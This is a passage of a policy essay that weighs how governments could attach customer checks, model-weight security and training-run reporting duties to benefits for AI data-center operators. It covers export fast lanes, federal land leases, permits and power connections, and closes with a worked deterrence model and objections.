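| Power connections | Federal Power Act and state utility laws | Almost every builder | Doubtful without new legislation |

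### Export approvals stop at the border

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and it exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review. The department can therefore attach almost any condition it can connect to the risk of an export. Requirements to check customers and secure model weights are easy to connect to that risk. A duty to report large training runs on exported chips probably would be too.

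An operator that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Texas exports nothing, so BIS has no approval to withhold. The November 2026 rule doesn't close this gap, because BIS wrote its rental limits for overseas data centers. A company that builds in both Texas and Malaysia might accept duties at home in return for approval to export chips to Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule used this kind of leverage when it made American companies with universal status keep half their computing power in the United States. BIS has no such leverage over a company that builds only in the United States. Even for a company that builds in both places, BIS would struggle to explain how an American customer's training run in Texas affects the risk of an export to Malaysia.

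Legal certainty could be a strong reward for operators that do need exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million over violations it had "reason to know" about, the first penalty of its kind.

The Trump administration has since built its own fast lane. A July 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to choose consortia, or groups of companies, to sell complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. By mid-July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times its estimate, and officials were warning that they had too few staff, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in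 November the Commerce Department picked 33 consortia, which will get priority in export reviews. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use in place of AI.

Commerce could add the three duties to the program with little legal difficulty, because no company has a right to a place in it. Each package must already include security measures for its models, and Morgan Lewis notes that consortia must show how they comply with export controls and end-user policies. Federal help under the program is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). Adding a customer-check standard and a reporting duty would be a modest change to the written requirements, but the department would need more staff to enforce them.

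It is less clear whether the program is valuable enough to support such duties. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A consortium that could have made the same sale without the program loses nothing if Commerce expels it. Rival fast lanes have a similar effect, because an operator that can use an easier route won't accept safety duties to use a harder one. For example, the State Department launched a program in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

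### Conditions in public contracts

A government can set almost any requirement for a service it buys, and FedRAMP sets security requirements for cloud services in this way. Requiring a cloud company to check all its other customers is legally harder. American presidents can set contracting policy to make procurement economical and efficient, and courts have asked how closely a condition serves that aim. Several federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' staff. An order requiring Amazon to report a private customer's training run would be open to the same challenge.

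Congress could go further by making customer checks and run reports a condition of selling cloud services to any federal agency. It could model the clause on Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecom equipment, even in systems unrelated to the government contract.

Such a clause would cover the large cloud providers, and it would work domestically. It would have little effect on operators that rent only to AI developers, because they have no federal sales to lose. The government would also face the same dependence on large suppliers that led FedRAMP to approve GCC High.

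### Federal land before and after July 2025

Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that came close to attaching all three duties to a domestic benefit. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites for frontier AI data centers and lease them to private companies. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned and their proposed security measures.

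The leases were to require security standards for everything stored at the site, including model weights. Operators had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the risks of models that anyone developed, ran or stored there. This went beyond anything in the export rules, since it concerned what a model could do as well as how large it was. Operators also had to report who had invested in the site and its models, and keep out investors whom the departments considered a security risk. These investor rules were a check on funding more than on customers.

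The order relied on the government's powers as a landlord. The military leasing statute, for example, lets the Secretary of Defense set terms he considers in the public interest. A company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere, and some might have, because lessees had to pay market rent, pay for environmental reviews, and match the site's power use hour by hour with new clean electricity. The departments were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027.

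President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before anyone had built a data center under it. The order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land but sets no conditions on customers, weights or training runs. It cites much the same landlord powers, so the government could still legally attach such conditions, though the administration has chosen not to.

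The land program has moved ahead. A former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, was one of 16 sites the Energy Department considered offering, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department has announced a similar project in Ohio and chosen a company to negotiate a lease in South Carolina. In Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus as part of a privately funded project worth more than $100 billion, with completion expected in 2031. The terms described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) concern power supply, electricity costs and jobs.

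Some vetting requirements remain. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has sections on barring "entities of concern" and on bidders' foreign connections. These apply to the company leasing the land, whereas a customer check would apply to whoever rents its computers. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department later stopped accepting the Oak Ridge proposals.

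A site like Paducah could house roughly 1.3 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so lease terms there would cover a lot of frontier training. Brookfield may rent the buildings to a cloud company that rents the chips to a developer, and the lease would have to bind all three. To cover arrangements like this, Biden's order placed its main duties on anyone "owning or operating" the data center.

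### Permits and power

The July 2025 order also speeds up federal permits for "Qualifying Projects". These include data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, enough for about 70,000 H100s, and projects with at least $500 million in committed spending. The order defines a data center project as one needing more than 100 megawatts for AI, so practically every one qualifies by size alone. Agencies can publish a timetable for a project's permits, reuse existing exemptions from environmental review and write new ones. The Commerce Department is also to arrange financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

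A president could amend the order to give priority only to operators that accept the three duties. Agencies have some freedom over which applications to handle first, although FAST-41 has its own statutory tests. Agencies have much less freedom over the permit itself. For example, an official deciding whether a builder may fill a wetland can set conditions about water, but has no evident authority to ask who will rent the computers. Grants and loans are legally simpler, since funders routinely set conditions and can demand repayment.

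Electricity is probably the benefit that builders want most. An operator renting out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would gain about $146 million in revenue by connecting its site a month earlier. A six-month head start would be worth more than almost any fine in current AI law.

A faster grid connection is the hardest benefit to make conditional on model safety. States regulate most connections between a utility and its customers, so Kentucky's utility commission still has to approve the power agreement for the Paducah campus. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the interstate grid, and the Federal Power Act forbids undue preference between customers. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the act's references to the public interest did not let federal power regulators pursue social goals unrelated to energy supply. A rule that moved safe AI operators up the queue would probably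 fail for the same reason. Regulators can reward operators that help the grid, and in 2025 the Energy Secretary suggested faster connection studies for large users that agree to have their power cut when supplies run short.

Another weakness of both permits and connections is that the operator receives the whole benefit at the start. Once the site is running, officials can't delay its permit, and a threat to disconnect a $100 billion data center won't be credible. Large operators will usually still want the fast lane for another site, because they plan the next one before they finish the last. For a company with only one project, a government could approve the campus in phases, with each approval depending on the company's conduct in earlier phases.

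### Plans in Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer data center builders faster planning decisions and help with power connections. By early 2026, England, Scotland and Wales all had zones. The government chooses sites mainly for their land, their power and how soon companies can build there. It could add safety duties for operators that move in, but the benefits are tied to the area, so officials would need a separate agreement with each company.

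The European Commission said in April 2025 that it would propose a Cloud and AI Development Act, with simpler permits for data centers that meet standards on resource efficiency and innovation. A trusted-operator program could use the same structure, with safety conditions in place of the energy ones. The EU also plans to help fund "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it can write security and reporting terms into the grants. Public contracts offer less room for such terms, because EU procurement law requires conditions to relate to what the government is buying. But the Commission needs a bargain less than Washington does, since the AI Act already lets it demand notice of large training runs.

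### One possible design

No single US government benefit is both valuable to domestic operators and easy to withdraw. A workable design would therefore have one office, probably in the Commerce Department, grant the status and let other agencies attach their benefits to it. An approved operator might get quicker export reviews, priority for federal permits and a chance to lease federal land. If it lost the status, it would lose all of these benefits for future projects, but its existing sites would keep running.

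The duties would grow with the size of the cluster. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and the times assume 40% utilization at 16-bit precision, as in the earlier calculations.

| Linked computing power | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 to 50,000 H100s | 14 months to two months | Check large customers and the companies behind them, and keep usage records |
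| 50,000 to 500,000 | Two months to six days | Also protect weights against criminals and insiders, and confirm the size of reported runs |
| More than 500,000 | Less than six days | Also accept resident inspectors and government power meters |

The lowest threshold corresponds to about 10 megawatts, the level at which BIS guidance from 2025 already advises chip sellers to look harder at a data center. Officials should count linked sites together, as Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule does, or operators would simply divide their clusters on paper. The system would run as follows:

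1. The operator lists its sites, owners, large customers and everyone with administrative access to its machines. Officials visit before any benefit begins.
2. Each operator pays a yearly fee, based on its computing power, into a central fund. The fund pays an assessor whom the office has picked at random from an approved list.
3. A second team repeats a fifth of the assessor's work without notice, and the assessor's pay depends partly on whether the results agree. Officials also pose as customers and try to smuggle out a worthless file the size of a model.
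4. Penalties follow a published scale. A missing record brings a small fine, an uncorrected failure stops new benefits for that site, and a concealed training run costs the company its status everywhere for three years.
5. The status expires after three years. Officials have to visit again before renewing it, and no new benefits flow while a renewal is overdue.

The random assignment and central payment come from the Gujarat experiment. Because the status expires, officials who are reluctant to revoke it can let a doubtful one lapse without having to prove a case against the company. Three years should also be long enough for an operator to plan around, provided renewal depends on its own conduct. An honest operator would suffer if the office fell behind on visits, so the law should guarantee the office enough staff or let the operator demand a decision by a fixed date.

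The fees need not be high. If 40 operators paid an average of $2 million a year, the fund would have $80 million, eight times FedRAMP's budget in March 2026. A $2 million fee is small compared with the cost of even 7,000 H100s, which is $210 million at $30,000 each.

### A worked example of compliance

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the status is worth *V* = $200 million to an operator, the fine for a breach is *F* = $10 million, and skipping a duty saves *c* = $20 million. The operator complies if the chance of detection and punishment satisfies

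$$p > \frac{c}{V + F} = \frac{20}{210} \approx 9.5\%$$

That looks achievable. Suppose the operator has 40 large customers and has waved two of them through without a proper check. If inspectors re-examine 20 files at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two is

$$1 - \frac{20 \times 19}{40 \times 39} \approx 76\%$$

If officials recognize a bad file when they see one, they need to withdraw trusted-operator status in only about one such case in eight for *p* to exceed 9.5%.

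Now suppose everyone knows that the government will never withdraw the status. *V* drops out of the calculation, and the operator complies only if 10*p* > 20. No amount of inspection is enough, because *p* would have to exceed 200%. The government would need a larger fine, or a penalty milder than withdrawal that it was willing to use.

A smaller penalty can deter better than a large one if officials are more willing to impose it. Suppose inspectors detect 60% of breaches, but officials withdraw the whole status in only 5% of those cases. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.05 × $210 million, or $6.3 million, and the operator cheats. If officials instead suspend new benefits worth $60 million in 80% of detected cases, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × $70 million, or $33.6 million. The operator now does better to comply, even though its maximum loss is a third as large.

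The design depends heavily on *c*, which officials can't observe. An operator that saves $20 million by neglecting customer files might gain $500 million by helping a developer conceal a run and release its model early. With the same *V* and *F*, the second breach wouldn't be deterred even if punishment were guaranteed.

### Objections

Small operators will object, with some reason, that a trusted status favors the largest companies, which already have compliance departments. Microsoft can bear a fixed cost of $3 million far more easily than a start-up can. Tiers and fees based on size reduce this disadvantage. Biden's land order had other remedies, such as reserving at least one site for a group of smaller companies if a qualified group applied, and requiring plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups on equal terms. Heim and colleagues expected oversight to have a limited effect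 on competition because it would apply only to providers and customers working at very large scale.

However, the kind of benefit matters more than they acknowledge. With enough staff, officials can process a trusted operator's export application faster without delaying anyone else's. But moving one company up the queue for scarce electricity pushes others down. That is a reason to avoid using grid connections as the reward, even if the law permitted it.

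Operators might also move abroad. A voluntary status gives them less reason to do so than a mandate would, because a company that dislikes the terms can stay and use the ordinary route. It might still choose a country with an equally fast lane and no safety duties. American export rules continue to apply to chips abroad to some extent, and BIS has said it will consider import restrictions and stricter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. But those threats concern Chinese access to chips. No country currently faces pressure to report an American developer's training run in its territory, so allied governments would have to agree on that separately.

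Developers that own their data centers are the most serious problem for the design because they would check and report on themselves. Assigned assessors and power meters help with detection but don't change the result when *c* is $500 million, so these companies need a legal duty with much larger penalties. A federal lease could also include the model evaluations that Biden's order required, which apply to the developer whether or not it is also the tenant.

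This design gives customers a new reason to worry about privacy, because the same assessor might visit Google one month and Amazon the next. Assessors should therefore examine customer files on site, take away only the results, and be barred from working for any AI developer for some time afterwards. Foreign public bodies are a harder case because they may not want American inspectors near their records, and Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could affect American clouds' ability to serve them. Operators could keep these customers on separate machines with too little capacity to train a frontier model, and inspectors could check that capacity without opening the files.

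The word "trusted" may also mislead investors and the public into thinking that the models are safe. An operator could carry out all three duties perfectly while its customer trained a dangerous model and correctly reported the run's size. A more neutral name, such as "registered operator", would help. So would barring companies from citing the status as a defense after an accident, and publishing each year how many tests operators failed. These changes wouldn't make the models themselves safer, and reassured officials may put off regulation that would do so.

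### Mandates and direct duties on developers

Congress could instead require every operator above a certain size to carry out the three duties, without offering a status in return. The best argument for a mandate is that it would cover companies that don't want the benefit, which may include the ones most worth watching. It would also work in Texas, where the export fast lane doesn't, and it doesn't depend on *V*. With a fine of $400 million and the same $20 million saving, an operator would comply whenever *p* exceeded 5%. Officials wouldn't have to find government land or speed up permits, and they would only have to threaten suppliers with fines.

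Britain has partly chosen this route. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, puts large data centers under a general legal duty to manage security risks and report incidents, with fines for failure. The duty isn't specific to model weights, but regulators could build on it.

In the United States the difficulty is political. Congress has not passed even the Remote Access Security Act, which has wide support and mainly concerns foreign users. At the launch of an industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary status suits that preference much better than a mandate would. The government could require some reporting without a new law,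 because the Defense Production Act lets it survey industry, and Biden's 2023 order relied on that act. But the act's maximum penalty is small, and Congress has to renew the act periodically.

The other alternative is to regulate developers and leave operators alone. Developers know far more than operators about what their models can do, and a developer's duties still apply when it changes cloud providers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all started by regulating developers. The US government can also act against a developer directly. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved to lift export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and that their users were expected to regain access.

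Direct duties on developers are clearly better than anything an operator can do to judge whether a run is dangerous. They are weaker for checking whether the developer told the truth, and they can't secure a building that someone else runs. Heim and colleagues presented oversight through providers as a complement to rules for developers, and that still seems right. If Congress were willing, it could require basic customer checks and reports on run size from every large operator, and ask developers for the rest. A trusted status would then be most useful for expensive extras, such as stronger weight security and resident inspectors, which few operators would accept without something in return.
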